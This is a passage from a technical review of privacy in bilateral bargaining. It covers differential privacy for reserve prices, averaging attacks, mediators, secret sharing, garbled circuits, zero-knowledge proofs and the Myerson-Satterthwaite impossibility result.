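
Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani (2024), in *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques*, define it for two databases that differ in one person's record. Rani applies it to two reserve prices, R and R′, that lie within a chosen distance of each other. A randomised way of bidding, M, satisfies the definition if, for every set S of possible offer sequences,

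Pr[M(R) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(R′) ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with R and R′ swapped. The two reserve prices must therefore produce offers that are hard to tell apart.

The number ε (epsilon) sets how hard it is to tell two reserve prices apart from the offers. If δ is zero, no sequence of offers can be more than e^ε times as likely under one reserve price as under the other, so by Bayes' rule the offers can't shift the seller's odds between the two by more than that factor. A seller that starts with even odds ends up at most 52.5 per cent confident if ε is 0.1, 73 per cent if it is 1 and 99.3 per cent if it is 5. Near and Darais (2023), in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a draft for the US standards institute NIST, report a consensus that an ε of 1 or less gives strong protection in most cases. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a guide for machine learning, treats values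 up to 10 as reasonable and anything higher as insufficient evidence of privacy on its own. *Differential Privacy* (2014), a paper on choosing ε, illustrates the risk of higher values with a program that has an ε of only 13.8. It publishes a person's record 99 per cent of the time if the record is in the database, and one time in a million if it isn't.

The number δ (delta) is an allowance for failure. For example, a buyer that announces its maximum once in 100,000 sessions, and otherwise bids the same way regardless of its maximum, satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.00001.

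The amount of noise a bargainer needs also depends on sensitivity and composition. Sensitivity is the most an offer can change when the reserve price moves by the chosen distance, and a more sensitive offer needs more noise. Composition is the rule that the values of ε add up over several offers. If one offer can shift the odds by a factor of e^ε₁ and the next by e^ε₂, together they can shift the odds by a factor of e^(ε₁ + ε₂).

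*Geo-Indistinguishability* (2012) had already used the idea behind Rani's comparison of nearby reserve prices, which Rani describes as novel. It blurs the location that a phone reports so that nearby places are harder to tell apart than distant ones.

### Noise that shrinks towards the deadline

Rani's buyer starts from the deadline formula for a concession curve, in which β sets the shape and the bid reaches the reserve price R in the last round, T. In each round, the buyer adds a draw from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of

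σₜ = σ_max × (1 − t / T)^γ

where σ_max is the peak noise and γ controls how fast it fades. About two thirds of draws fall within one standard deviation of zero. This formula would leave the last bid with no noise at all, so Rani sets a floor of 0.05. Finally, the buyer clips the bid, which means that it replaces any bid above R with R and any bid below a set minimum with that minimum.

Rani calculates the privacy loss in each round as the sensitivity divided by σₜ, then adds up the losses. The noise is measured on a scale where 0 is the lowest simulated budget, $2,000, and 1 is the highest, $8,000. Rani sets the sensitivity to 1, so the guarantee is meant to cover any two budgets in that range.

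For example, a buyer might have a budget of $5,000, a starting point of $2,000, three rounds, β and γ both equal to 1, and the peak noise that Rani recommends, 0.25 or $1,500.

| Round | Bid before noise | Standard deviation of noise | Error of a budget estimate from this bid alone | Chance of clipping at the budget | Rani's ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,000 | $1,000 | $3,000 | 2.3% | 6 |
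| 2 | $4,000 | $500 | $750 | 2.3% | 12 |
| 3 | $5,000 | $300 | $300 | 50% | 20 |

Under this formula, early offers reveal the least about the budget. A $300 difference in budget changes the first bid by $100 and the last by $300. Rani concentrates the noise in the opening rounds, reasoning that early offers reveal the most, so the noise is smallest where the bid depends most on the budget. A seller can exploit this by refusing to settle until the last round.

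### The test on simulated negotiations

Rani tested the method on 3,000 synthetic negotiations. The test used three kinds of model to try to predict the budget to within $300: XGBoost and a random forest, which both combine many decision trees, and a neural network.

| Measure | Without noise | With peak noise of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses, XGBoost | 81.7% | 38.5% |
| Correct guesses, random forest | 83.3% | 40.2% |
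| Correct guesses, neural network | 83.0% | 32.5% |
| Sessions that end in a deal | 97.0% | 90.4% |
| Agreed price as a share of the budget | 0.890 | 0.908 |

The noise removed much, but not all, of the models' advantage over always guessing the middle, which succeeds 10 per cent of the time. Sessions also took 43 per cent more rounds, and the share that failed rose from 3.0 to 9.6 per cent. The noisy last bid probably caused some of those failures. The last bid normally equals the budget, so any seller willing to sell at that price can accept. Noise puts half of the last bids below the budget, by $239 on average, which is too low for a seller whose minimum is only just below the budget.

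Rani also varied the peak noise. The last column of the table gives the lowest total ε that Rani's formula allows over three rounds, whatever the value of γ.

| Peak noise | In dollars | Correct guesses, average of the three models | Agreed price as a share of the budget | Sessions that end in a deal | Total ε, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 300 | 68.5% | 0.889 | 93.2% | 60 |
| 0.10 | 600 | 56.5% | 0.900 | 91.2% | 40 |
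| 0.25 | 1,500 | 41.5% | 0.908 | 91.8% | 28 |
| 0.50 | 3,000 | 30.0% | 0.932 | 90.5% | 24 |
| 1.00 | 6,000 | 26.5% | 0.954 | 90.5% | 22 |

Rani attributes the small difference in deals at 0.25, 91.8 against 90.4 per cent, to separate random draws.

The paper calls the agreed price divided by the budget the "Nash surplus" and treats a higher score as better, although a higher score means the buyer pays more. On a budget of $5,000, the price rises from $4,450 without noise to $4,540 at the recommended noise level and $4,770 at the highest, so the buyer's gain falls from $550 to $460 and then to $230. Rani explains the higher score by saying that clipping removes upward noise and keeps downward noise, but that would lower the bids. More likely, the score rises because sellers accept when noise raises a bid and wait when it lowers one.

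The models had been trained only on negotiations without noise, so Rani added an adaptive neural network that adjusts to it. This network guessed correctly 34.1 per cent of the time, a small improvement on the ordinary network's 32.5 per cent, and Rani takes this as evidence of robustness. But the random forest scored 40.2 per cent without adapting, so the adaptive network was a weak attacker.

A much simpler attack should beat all of them whenever a session runs to the last round. The observer guesses that the budget is the last bid plus $299. Half of the time, clipping sets that bid equal to the budget, so the guess is $299 too high, which is within the tolerance. Otherwise the bid is below the budget, and the guess is still within the tolerance unless the shortfall is more than about $600, or two standard deviations. The guess therefore succeeds about 98 per cent of the time. The trained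 models did far worse, so either few sessions reached the last round or the models made poor use of the last bid.

### What the formal guarantee allows

With a peak noise of 0.25, the first two rounds each add at least 4 to ε and the last adds 20, for a total of at least 28. Since e²⁸ is about 1.4 trillion, an offer sequence could be over a trillion times as likely under one budget as under another. Rani acknowledges that the total may be large and relies on the simulation as practical evidence. The paper also lists privacy budgets from 0.1 to 5 among its settings, but none of the five noise levels gives a total close to that range, because the last round alone adds 20. By Rani's formula, a total of 5 would need noise of $3,600 in every round, including the last.

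The correct total is much higher than 28. The standard formula for normally distributed noise multiplies sensitivity / σ by √(2 ln(1.25 / δ)), which is about 4.8 when δ is 0.00001. Rani omits this factor and calls the result conservative. Including it would not fully fix the calculation, because the original proof covers only an ε of up to 1, as Fioretto and colleagues note, and *Reviewing and Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2019) proves that the formula fails when ε is large. Rani also cites a theorem on "advanced composition" as a remedy for the high privacy loss in the last round. But the theorem's bound includes a term of T × ε₀², where ε₀ is the privacy loss per round, so it exceeds plain addition whenever ε₀ is greater than 1.

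Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*, set out an exact method. Sensitivity divided by σ is a different measure, μ, and the values for separate rounds combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. Here μ is at least √(4² + 4² + 20²), or 20.8. The conversion is

δ = Φ(μ/2 − ε/μ) − e^ε × Φ(−μ/2 − ε/μ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw is below x. With δ at 0.00001, this gives an ε of about 300.

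A large ε can exaggerate a leak, because the conversion discards information. Terada and colleagues show this for the 2020 US census, whose published ε of 19.61 suggests almost no protection. They calculate that an attacker who accepts a 5 per cent false-alarm rate is limited as if ε were only 2.94. Rani's guarantee is still weak under the same check. With μ at 20 or more, an attacker with that false-alarm rate could tell a budget of $2,000 from one of $8,000 practically every time, because the last bids would differ by $6,000, 20 times the standard deviation of the noise.

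The noise is better at hiding the difference between two close budgets. With the settings of the worked example, μ is 1.08 for budgets $300 apart, so an ideal observer choosing between them after one session would be right 71 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing.

This assumes that the buyer doesn't clip its bids at its true budget, but in the tests it did. With clipping, a buyer with a budget of $5,000 makes a last bid of exactly $5,000 half of the time, while a buyer with a budget of $5,001 almost never does. The definition can then hold only if δ is at least one half, however large ε is. Rani's proof relies on the rule that further processing of a noisy result reveals nothing new, but Fioretto and colleagues state this rule only for processing that doesn't depend on the secret data.

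Rani acknowledges the problem, assumes in the proof that the buyer clips its bids at a public ceiling above its budget, and recommends doing the same in practice. But the last bid before noise equals the budget, so half of the noisy last bids would exceed the budget unless the buyer first lowered its target. The proof also covers only the offers, and a buyer leaks information when it accepts or refuses the seller's prices according to its true maximum. Its response times may leak information too, because the method doesn't randomise them.

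### Averaging over repeated sessions

If a buyer's reserve price stays the same across sessions and the buyer adds new noise in each one, the seller can average out the noise. The average of m independent errors is typically √m times smaller than a single error. *Revealing the True Cost of Locally Differentially Private Protocols* (2023) describes this "averaging attack" on people who repeatedly send a data collector noisy versions of the same figure.

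The table applies it to the worked example, without clipping and with a seller that knows the buyer's formula. Combining all three bids in a session by Zhao and colleagues' rule for merging noisy results gives an error of $277, only slightly less than the $300 from the last bid alone.

| Sessions | Typical error of the seller's estimate | Chance of correctly choosing between two budgets $300 apart |
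|---|---|---|
| 1 | $277 | 71% |
| 4 | $139 | 86% |
| 12 | $80 | 97% |
| 36 | $46 | 99.9% |

To keep the error at $277 after 36 sessions, the buyer would need six times as much noise in each session, with a standard deviation of $1,800 in the last round.

Clipping noisy bids at the true budget makes repeated sessions much more revealing. Random bids almost never repeat to the cent, so if two sessions have the same last bid, that bid is the budget. After ten sessions that run to the last round, there is a 99 per cent chance that at least two last bids have matched.

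A privacy budget, meaning a cap on total ε, therefore has to cover the whole relationship. Near and Darais illustrate a similar distinction for databases with a customer who buys 610 of the 632 lattes a coffee stand sells in a month. Protecting each purchase separately can still reveal that this customer bought a lot of lattes. *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017) found that Apple's software limited the ε of each item it collected to 1 or 2, but allowed a total of up to 16 a day and renewed the allowance every day.

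### Alternatives to fresh noise

The buyer can draw its noise once and reuse it. If the stored noise for the last round is −$200, a buyer with a budget of $5,000 ends every session at $4,800, and a seller who averages the final offers still gets $4,800. *RAPPOR* (2014), a system for collecting statistics from users' devices, uses the same method. Each device stores a noisy answer and bases all its reports on it, which keeps the total ε fixed however many reports it sends.

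Reusing the same noise protects a reserve price less well when that price changes. If the budget falls by $400, the last bid falls by exactly $400. To hide the size of the change, the buyer could prepare a separate noisy figure for each possible budget. *Collecting Telemetry Data Privately* (2017) analyses this approach for software usage data and finds that a new response reveals only that the value has changed, not what it was or is. But if the budget drifts between $4,990 and $5,010, the buyer sends many independent figures for nearly the same budget, and the seller can again average out the noise.

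A buyer can also add noise to its limit instead of its bids, by drawing a random substitute and bargaining as though that were its true maximum. *Metric-based local differential privacy for statistical applications* (2018) applies this approach to data that people randomize before sharing, with protection that weakens as two values get further apart. Bargaining this way solves the clipping problem, because the buyer can clip its bids at the substitute. Its offers, answers and decision to walk away reveal no more about the true limit than the substitute does, as long as the buyer doesn't consult the true limit again.

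Suppose the buyer creates a substitute limit by subtracting $900 from its true limit and adding noise with a scale of $300 from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and tails that shrink exponentially. For two true limits $300 apart, ε is 1, and it stays at 1 for the whole relationship if the buyer keeps the same substitute. The $900 margin keeps the substitute below the true limit 97.5 per cent of the time. Otherwise, the buyer might agree to pay more than its true limit. It could prevent this by checking prices against that limit before agreeing, but the guarantee would then need a δ of up to 9 per cent.

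The seller may still discover the substitute exactly and push the price up to it. With a true limit of $5,000 and a substitute of $4,100, the buyer pays at least $900 less than its limit on every deal, but it loses every deal with a seller whose minimum is between $4,100 and $5,000. The margin protects the buyer's money, and the noise prevents a seller that knows the margin from adding it to the substitute to recover the true limit. If the true limit changes, the buyer has to draw again, and five draws bring the total ε to 5.

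A concession curve that ignores the limit, such as equal raises of $250, needs no noise. Its bids reveal nothing about the limit (ε is zero) until the buyer stops, and stopping reveals the limit to within $250. To make stopping less revealing, the buyer can combine this curve with a substitute limit. Sessions that settle early then reveal only that the substitute is at least as high as the agreed price, and those that reach the stopping point reveal the substitute to within $250. For a persistent reserve price, this combination looks better than Rani's method, because repetition doesn't weaken its protection and the last bid doesn't depend directly on the true limit. It still loses some trades, and nobody appears to have tested it against an opponent that learns.

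### Noise in the seller's prices

Most other work on differential privacy in trade adds randomness to the seller's or broker's pricing rule. *Privacy-Preserving Dynamic Personalized Pricing with Demand Learning* (2020) requires the sequence of posted prices to have nearly the same distribution if one customer's data changes. This prevents people who see the prices from working out that customer's data, but the seller still sees all of it.

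*Private Learning in Bilateral Trade* (Di Gregorio, Fusco and colleagues, 2026) studies a broker that learns a trading rule from past buyers' and sellers' valuations. The broker posts one price to both sides to maximise the gains from trade. Without noise, changing a single past valuation can completely change the best price, so the price may expose that valuation. The broker can instead choose a price at random from a fixed list, favouring prices that would have produced larger gains on past data. The probability of each price is proportional to e^(ε × score), where the score is the gain it would have produced.

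Di Gregorio and colleagues prove that no private method works for every distribution of valuations, since the best price may depend on exact figures that a fixed list of prices misses. A private method can work if the valuations aren't too concentrated at any point. It then needs about 1/α² + 1/(εα) past trades to come within α of the best average gain, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With α at 0.01 and ε at 1, the first term is 10,000 and the second is 100, so privacy adds little to the data the broker needs.

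This kind of noise also weakens the ratchet effect. Di Gregorio and colleagues cite a result by McSherry and Talwar that a differentially private pricing rule is approximately truthful, meaning a buyer can gain at most 2ε by lying. If a buyer's answer barely affects later prices, the buyer gains little by refusing a good price today. *Nash Incentive-compatible Online Mechanism Learning via Weakly Differentially Private Online Learning* (2024) uses this idea to control the incentives of bidders that plan ahead. *Differentially Private Online Item Pricing* (Huh, 2023) applies it to repeated sales with unlimited stock. Huh's rule hides each buyer's bid and choice of item, and its regret grows no faster than √T × log T. With small changes, the regret still grows more slowly than T when buyers bid strategically over several rounds.

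These methods need many buyers. A buyer that returns 12 times supplies 12 records, and by Fioretto and colleagues' rule for groups of records, the bound for all 12 is 12ε, not ε. A seller with only one customer could protect that customer by making its prices almost independent of the customer's answers, but its price would then be nearly fixed and it would learn almost nothing useful.

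## Trusted intermediaries and secure computation

The other side can still study offers that have noise added to them. To avoid this, both sides can skip exchanging offers and give their reserve prices to a mediator, or to a joint computation that replaces one, and see only the result. In Buron and colleagues' screening rule, for example, the third party announces only whether a zone of agreement exists.

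### Bids that only a mediator sees

A mediator can hide bids while the two sides keep making concessions. In *Robust Bilateral Trade and Mediated Bargaining*, Copic and Ponsati (2008) analyse traders who send new bids over time to a mediator, who keeps the bids secret until they are compatible. In the equilibria they study, neither trader would regret its strategy after learning the other's reserve price. Every pair with a zone of agreement trades, but only after a delay. In a related model, *Mediation*, only a passive auctioneer sees the concessions.

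The buyer can still learn something from the mediator's silence. If the buyer has bid 100 and the mediator has announced nothing, the buyer knows that the seller is asking more than 100. But the buyer can't tell whether the seller's minimum is above 100 or the seller is conceding slowly, and it has no series of asks to fit a concession curve to.

Comola and Fafchamps (2025), in *Experimental Evidence on Covert Bargaining Markets*, tested hidden bids with human players and a software mediator. If the bid exceeds the ask, the deal goes through, the buyer pays the bid, the seller receives the ask, and the software keeps the difference. Suppose the seller of the machine part asks 90 and the buyer bids 110. The buyer pays 110, the seller receives 90 and the software keeps 20, so neither side can work out the other's offer from what it pays or receives. If the software kept only a fixed fee and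 returned the rest, the refund would reveal the other side's offer.

The experiment ran at the Paris School of Economics in 2019, with 22 groups of six players who could make up to ten deals per game. When players could submit only one sealed bid per deal, they completed 27 per cent of the profitable deals. When they could revise their bids, they completed at least 60 per cent, and the software's share of the gains stayed low. Buyers received almost all of the extra gain.

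Most players raised their bids one unit at a time until the deal formed. In a deal between two parties, this reveals the other side's current bid. If 91 is the first bid to succeed, the seller must be asking 90. A buyer that started at 110 could find the same figure by lowering its bid until the deal disappeared, because players could revise bids freely while bargaining was open. The buyer still doesn't learn the seller's minimum, because the asking price may include a margin above it. The experiment doesn't test how well that margin protects a reserve price that stays the same across games, since the players' values changed with every game.

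### Splitting a secret among trustees

A mediator who collects reserve prices can misuse them. *Ideal electronic negotiations* (US patent 5,615,269, from a 1996 application) proposes a "blind negotiation" in which several trustees check whether a deal is possible without learning either party's reserve price.

Each side splits its secret into shares. For example, a buyer with a maximum of 120 might pick a slope at random, such as 7, and draw the line 120 + 7x. It gives the first trustee the line's height at x = 1, which is 127, and gives the next two the heights at x = 2 and x = 3, which are 134 and 141. Any two trustees could work out the line and recover 120, but a single share is consistent with every possible maximum. Real schemes use remainders after division by a large prime number, so the size of a share doesn't help anyone guess the maximum.

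Trustees can do arithmetic on shares without reconstructing the secrets. If the seller splits its minimum of 80 with a slope of −3, its shares are 77, 74 and 71. The trustees subtract the seller's shares from the buyer's and get 50, 60 and 70, which are shares of the gap of 40. Announcing the gap would reveal too much, so in one version of the patent the trustees test each possible price separately. Each side enters 0 if it would trade at that price and another number if it wouldn't. The trustees compute the difference between the two entries, multiplied by a secret random number. The result is 0 if both sides would trade at that price and a meaningless number otherwise.

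If no result is 0, the two sides learn only that no deal is possible. But if a deal is possible, the zeros run from 80 to 120, which reveals both reserve prices exactly. The patent allows this disclosure because its method is meant to protect the prices only when no agreement is possible.

The method relies on most participants being honest. The patent also describes a version with one trustee, who checks whether a scrambled value from the buyer appears in a scrambled list from the seller. The trustee can't read either price, but could pass the seller's list to the buyer, who could use it to work out the seller's price. Adding more trustees doesn't help, since any of them could leak the list. A tamper-proof chip could replace the trustee if both sides trust its maker.

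### Computing a price without a mediator

Two parties can also do the computation themselves. *Ransomware Negotiation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to attacks in which criminals encrypt an organisation's files and demand payment for the key. The victim is in effect a buyer with a secret maximum price, and the attacker is a seller with a secret minimum. The victim's losses grow every day its systems are down, so it gains from a quick settlement.

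The protocol uses a garbled circuit, which lets two computers evaluate a formula without showing each other their inputs.

1. The two sides agree on a pricing rule and a time for the exchange. The victim's maximum depends on the time, because the files lose value to it as the damage mounts.
2. The victim's computer writes the rule as a circuit of simple gates, each of which turns two bits into one. For every wire in the circuit, it creates one random label that stands for 0 and another that stands for 1. It encrypts each gate so that a pair of input labels unlocks only the correct output label.
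3. It sends the attacker the encrypted circuit and the labels for the victim's own inputs. The attacker can't tell which labels stand for 0 and which for 1.
4. The attacker obtains the labels for its own inputs through oblivious transfer, a procedure in which it receives one label from each pair and the victim can't see which one it took.
5. The attacker unlocks the gates one after another until it has the labels for the price. Both sides decode the price and check that the other followed the protocol.

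Each side enters its limit and two random strings. The circuit combines the strings into coin tosses that neither side controls and uses them to set the price. The rule also uses a number q between 0 and 1/2, which both sides know. The table shows the possible outcomes if q is 1/4 and the victim enters 120.

| Attacker's entry | Price | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 | 30 (two thirds of the time) or 120 (one third) | 60 |
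| Above 30 and up to 120 | 0 or 120, with equal probability | 60 |
| Above 120 | No deal | – |

When the price is 0 in the middle row, the attacker has to hand over the key for nothing.

The computation took between 19 and 52 milliseconds, depending on the precision of the numbers. Both programs ran on the same computer, so these times don't include network delay.

### Whether the ransomware rule rewards honesty

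Zhang and colleagues claim that the rule is Bayesian incentive-compatible, meaning that each side does best by entering its true limit if it expects the other to do the same. This holds for the victim if attackers' minimums are spread evenly from zero upwards. The proof for the attacker omits the case where the attacker is better off with no deal than with a deal at the average price.

Every deal pays the attacker half of the victim's entry on average. An attacker with a minimum of 80 that enters 80 against a victim at 120 therefore expects 60, a loss of 20. It wants a deal only if the victim's entry is at least 160, so it should enter 160. In general, every attacker should enter twice its minimum. The average result is then the same as if the victim had made a take-it-or-leave-it offer of half its maximum.

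Another problem is that the published circuit outputs only the price and uses 0 for a rejection, so the two sides can't tell from a 0 whether they have no deal or the attacker owes the victim a free key. If attackers keep the key whenever the output is 0, even one with a low minimum gains by overstating it. An attacker whose minimum is 20 gains an average of 40 by entering 20 and 50 by entering 31.

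### What the result gives away

The circuit hides the entries during the computation, but the price depends on them, so it can reveal information about them. In the ransomware mechanism, any positive price is either the victim's entry or a fraction q of it. If q is one quarter and the price is 120, the attacker knows that the victim entered 120 or 480, and may be able to rule out one of these from the victim's public accounts. A failed negotiation also reveals that the victim's entry was below the attacker's.

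The leak is simpler if the price is the midpoint of the two limits. A seller with a minimum of 80 that sees a price of 100 can calculate the buyer's maximum:

2 × 100 − 80 = 120

Encryption can't prevent this, because the seller uses only its own entry and a price it has to know. According to the patent, either side can do this calculation. If the buyer's reserve price stays the same, the seller can enter 120 in the next session, and the midpoint will also be 120.

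A pricing rule that depends less on the entries reveals less about them. Suppose both sides agree on a price of 100 before they enter their limits, and the computation outputs only whether both limits allow it. After a deal, the seller knows that the buyer's maximum is at least 100, as it would after any honest sale at that price. But the two sides would miss a possible deal if the seller's minimum were 105 and the buyer's maximum were 120.

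### Asking the same question again

Even a yes-or-no answer reveals a lot if a party can keep asking. *Device-Native Autonomous Agents for Privacy-Preserving Negotiations* (Roy and Singh, 2026) describes software agents that run on their users' devices and first test for a zone of agreement. The two devices compare encrypted limits and learn only whether the limits overlap. The test takes 120 milliseconds on a high-end device. Roy and Singh report that it raises the success rate by 8 per cent because it prevents hopeless negotiations.

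Suppose the buyer's maximum is 120 and the seller knows only that it lies between 0 and 200. If the seller can repeat the test with false minimums, it can run the same halving search as with monthly posted prices. After ten tests, it knows that the maximum is between 119.92 and 120.12, a range about a thousandth as wide as the original. At 120 milliseconds each, the tests would take 1.2 seconds. The seller lost four sales in the search with posted prices but would lose none here, because a test isn't an offer.

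One remedy is to make the entries binding. Under the patent, the two sides can sign an agreement beforehand to trade if the computation finds a deal. A seller that enters 100 against a buyer at 120 must then sell at the midpoint of 110, which ends its search. But the seller still loses nothing when the computation finds no deal, so it can start at 200 and lower its entry by 5 each time. On its seventeenth entry, 120, it sells at 120 and gets the entire gain of 40. Binding entries therefore also need a limit on the number of attempts.

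If each test halves the range, the seller can narrow it from 200 to 25 with three tests. But the limit on tests has to apply for as long as the reserve price stays the same. A seller allowed three tests a month can run nine in a quarter, enough to narrow the range to about 0.4. The protocol also has to recognise the seller if it returns under another name.

Fees are harder to set. In the earlier example of a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, knowing the buyer's exact maximum raised the seller's average gain from 18 to 36. Over twelve monthly sales, this knowledge would be worth up to 216 if the buyer kept accepting, so the fee would have to exceed 21.60 per test to make ten tests unprofitable. An honest seller would then pay more for one test than the 18 it gains on average from a session without that knowledge.

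The patent suggests paying the trustee a percentage of the highest possible price, whether or not a deal follows. The fee is mainly a way to pay a trustee who doesn't learn the value of the goods when a negotiation fails, but it also makes probing cost money. The patent also penalizes buyers who never intend to trade. A seller who suspects this can ask the trustee to open both entries, and a buyer found to have acted in bad faith may have to pay a fine or buy at the highest possible price. Opening the entries also exposes the seller's minimum, which gives the seller some reason not to complain.

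### Secret entries can still be false

Cryptography protects the parties' entries whether or not they are true. As in the earlier screening example, a buyer with a maximum of 120 can still gain by entering 80. Under the midpoint rule, and with the same spread of honest sellers as in that example, every buyer should enter two thirds of its maximum. A seller that knows this can estimate the buyer's maximum from the price. If the seller enters its true minimum of 60 and the price is 70, the buyer entered 80 and its maximum is probably 120.

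A different pricing rule could reward honesty. But Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that, when a zone of agreement is possible but not certain, no such rule can also ensure that every worthwhile trade happens without an outside subsidy.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Roy and Singh's agents attach one to every offer to show that it falls within the agent's private price range. Each proof takes 80 milliseconds. The other side still sees up to ten rounds of offers and can fit a concession curve to them. The proof may even help with this, because it confirms that a buyer's bid is within the limit the buyer has set, which a seller would normally have to assume. Roy and Singh acknowledge that inference from behaviour remains a challenge, and Rani proposes randomised bidding as a complement to such proofs.

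A proof also can't show that the limit is genuine. Gopalakrishna (2026) explains in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* that a proof concerns only the committed value, the number that the prover locked in beforehand. In Gopalakrishna's example, a trading agent proves that a client's order is within a set limit without revealing the order's size. To show that the size is genuine, the system adds a certificate from protected hardware that a particular program read the value. So far, Gopalakrishna has tested this with a mock certifying authority.

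The same method could certify a purchasing department's approved budget. But a reserve price often depends on what the buyer could get elsewhere, which may not be recorded in any database. A buyer with an approved budget of 150 and an alternative at 120 could truthfully certify the 150 but would refuse to pay more than 120.

### Paying for truthful answers

In *A Faithful Mechanism for Incremental Multi-Agent Agreement Problems*, Farhadi and Jennings (2021) address honesty directly and use no central authority. In their main example, agents schedule meetings for people who want to keep their calendars private. One agent proposes several meeting times at once, and the others score each one from 0 (impossible) up to a top score (fully satisfactory).

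The two extreme scores are free, but the scores in between cost points in an artificial currency, and lower scores cost more. If the group chooses a time that an agent can manage but doesn't like, that agent receives points to use in later negotiations. The rewards cancel out the costs on average, so agents have no reason to complain about every option just to collect points. The agent that made the proposals pays these rewards, which gives it a reason to choose a time that suits the others.

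Farhadi and Jennings also measure leakage in a way that suits repeated dealings. They start from what the other side learned in earlier negotiations and measure how much further a message moves its belief from the one the agent would like it to hold. Suppose a seller thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the buyer would pay 110, and the buyer would like the seller to think the chance is 50 per cent. If the buyer reveals that it would pay 110, the seller's belief rises to 100 per cent. The distance from the preferred belief grows from 10 to 50 percentage points, so the leak is 40 points. Revealing the same fact next month leaks nothing more because the seller already knows it.

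The protocol limits how many options an agent may propose per round. Proposing every option at once would find the best one quickly but reveal everyone's preferences. With smaller batches, the agents may agree before discussing most of the options, but they may also need more rounds and miss a better option.

The method suits scheduling meetings better than negotiating prices. Farhadi and Jennings assume that failing to agree is infinitely bad, so nobody risks it by rejecting an option they could accept. But a buyer of machine parts can usually walk away, and marking an option as impossible uses no points. A buyer whose maximum is 120 could therefore reject every price above 90.

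### Private from the organiser or from the other side

An organiser that asks participants fewer questions learns less about them, but the participants can learn something from the questions it skips. Gao and Tang (2026) study this conflict in auctions in *Private From Whom?*. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays its own bid, the auctioneer sees every bid, while the losers learn only that someone beat them. In a descending auction, the auctioneer lowers the price until someone accepts. The auctioneer never learns exactly what the losers would have bid, but every loser sees the price at which the auction stops, which is the winning price.

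Gao and Tang prove that the conflict extends beyond these two formats to any case where a participant's answer affects the outcome in some situations but not in others, and the participant couldn't tell from the outcome alone which situation it was in. If the organiser always asks, it sometimes learns something it didn't need, but if it asks only when the answer matters, the participant learns about the others from whether it was asked.

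The theorem applies to any rule that turns private information into an outcome, so it also covers bargaining between two parties. Suppose an organiser wants to know whether a buyer and a seller will both accept a price of 100. It could ask the seller first, and ask the buyer only if the seller agrees. If the seller refuses, the organiser learns nothing about the buyer. But a buyer who would pay at most 90 can tell whether the seller accepted 100 by whether it is asked. If the organiser always asks both, this buyer learns nothing about the seller's answer, because its own refusal already rules out a deal. However, the organiser then learns the buyer's answer even when the seller has refused and that answer can't change the outcome.

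Gao and Tang's comparisons between auction formats carry over less well to bargaining. They place a format on the "privacy frontier" if no other format with the same outcomes reveals less to someone without revealing more to someone else. The sealed-bid auction in which the winner pays the second-highest bid is not on the frontier, because an ascending auction produces the same result while revealing less to the auctioneer and no more to the bidders. The ascending auction stops when the second-highest bidder drops out, so the auctioneer never learns the winner's limit. When a single buyer bargains with a single seller, there is no rival bidder whose exit could set the price.

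The theorem also assumes that the organiser talks to each participant directly, without cryptography or an outside mediator. A garbled circuit avoids the conflict because no organiser reads the answers, and the two computers perform the same steps whatever the inputs. Gao and Tang warn that participants have to understand such tools or trust that they work, and that advances in quantum computing may undermine their security.

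## What concealment costs in lost and delayed trades

Two bargainers who hide their reserve prices will sometimes miss a deal that would have suited them both. A better protocol can reduce that loss, but often can't remove it. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no protocol can make every worthwhile trade happen when the following conditions all hold:

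- Each side knows its own reserve price but not the other's, and neither price gives any clue to the other.
- Each reserve price could fall anywhere within some range, and the two ranges overlap, so a zone of agreement is possible but not certain.
- Each side already knows its own reserve price when it decides whether to take part, and it takes part only if it doesn't expect to lose.
- No outsider adds money.
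- Both sides want the highest average gain and don't mind risk.

The proof covers every protocol by using an argument that economists call the revelation principle. In any bargaining game where both sides have settled on their best strategies, they could instead report their reserve prices to a trusted program, which would work out what each side would have done in the game and impose the result. If a side could gain by lying to the program, it could also have gained in the original game by bargaining as though it had a different reserve price, so its strategy wouldn't have been the best one. Neither side therefore has a reason to lie, and any result that is impossible for a program that gets honest reports is also impossible for alternating offers, noisy bids, mediators and garbled circuits.

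### Why honesty costs money

Suppose the seller's minimum and the buyer's maximum are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. A zone of agreement exists half the time, and its average width is 1/3 when it does, so two sides that knew both figures would together gain an average of 1/6 per session.

A program can encourage honest entries by charging the buyer the seller's entry and paying the seller the buyer's entry. The buyer's entry then affects whether it trades but not what it pays, so it has no reason to understate. But if the seller enters 0.3 and the buyer 0.7, the buyer pays 0.3 and the seller receives 0.7, so someone else has to cover the 0.4 difference. This shortfall arises because each side receives the whole gain from the trade, which the trade produces only once. The shortfall averages 1/6, equal to the average total gain from trade.

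Switching to another rule that rewards honesty and completes every worthwhile trade wouldn't remove the shortfall. Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, show that any such rule gives each side the same average payoff as this one, apart from a fixed fee or bonus. The program can't cover its shortfall with an entry fee, because a buyer with a maximum of 0 or a seller with a minimum of 1 never gains from trading and would refuse to pay. It can't exempt such bargainers, because others would then claim to have the same limits.

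Myerson and Satterthwaite's formula for the smallest subsidy that would solve the problem is

Subsidy = ∫ F_S(t) × (1 − F_B(t)) dt

where F_S(t) is the chance that the seller's minimum is below t, and F_B(t) the chance that the buyer's maximum is. The integral runs from the buyer's lowest possible maximum to the seller's highest possible minimum. In the example it is ∫ t(1 − t) dt from 0 to 1, or 1/6. The subsidised program would also leak everything, because the price the buyer pays is the seller's minimum.

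### When the theorem does not apply

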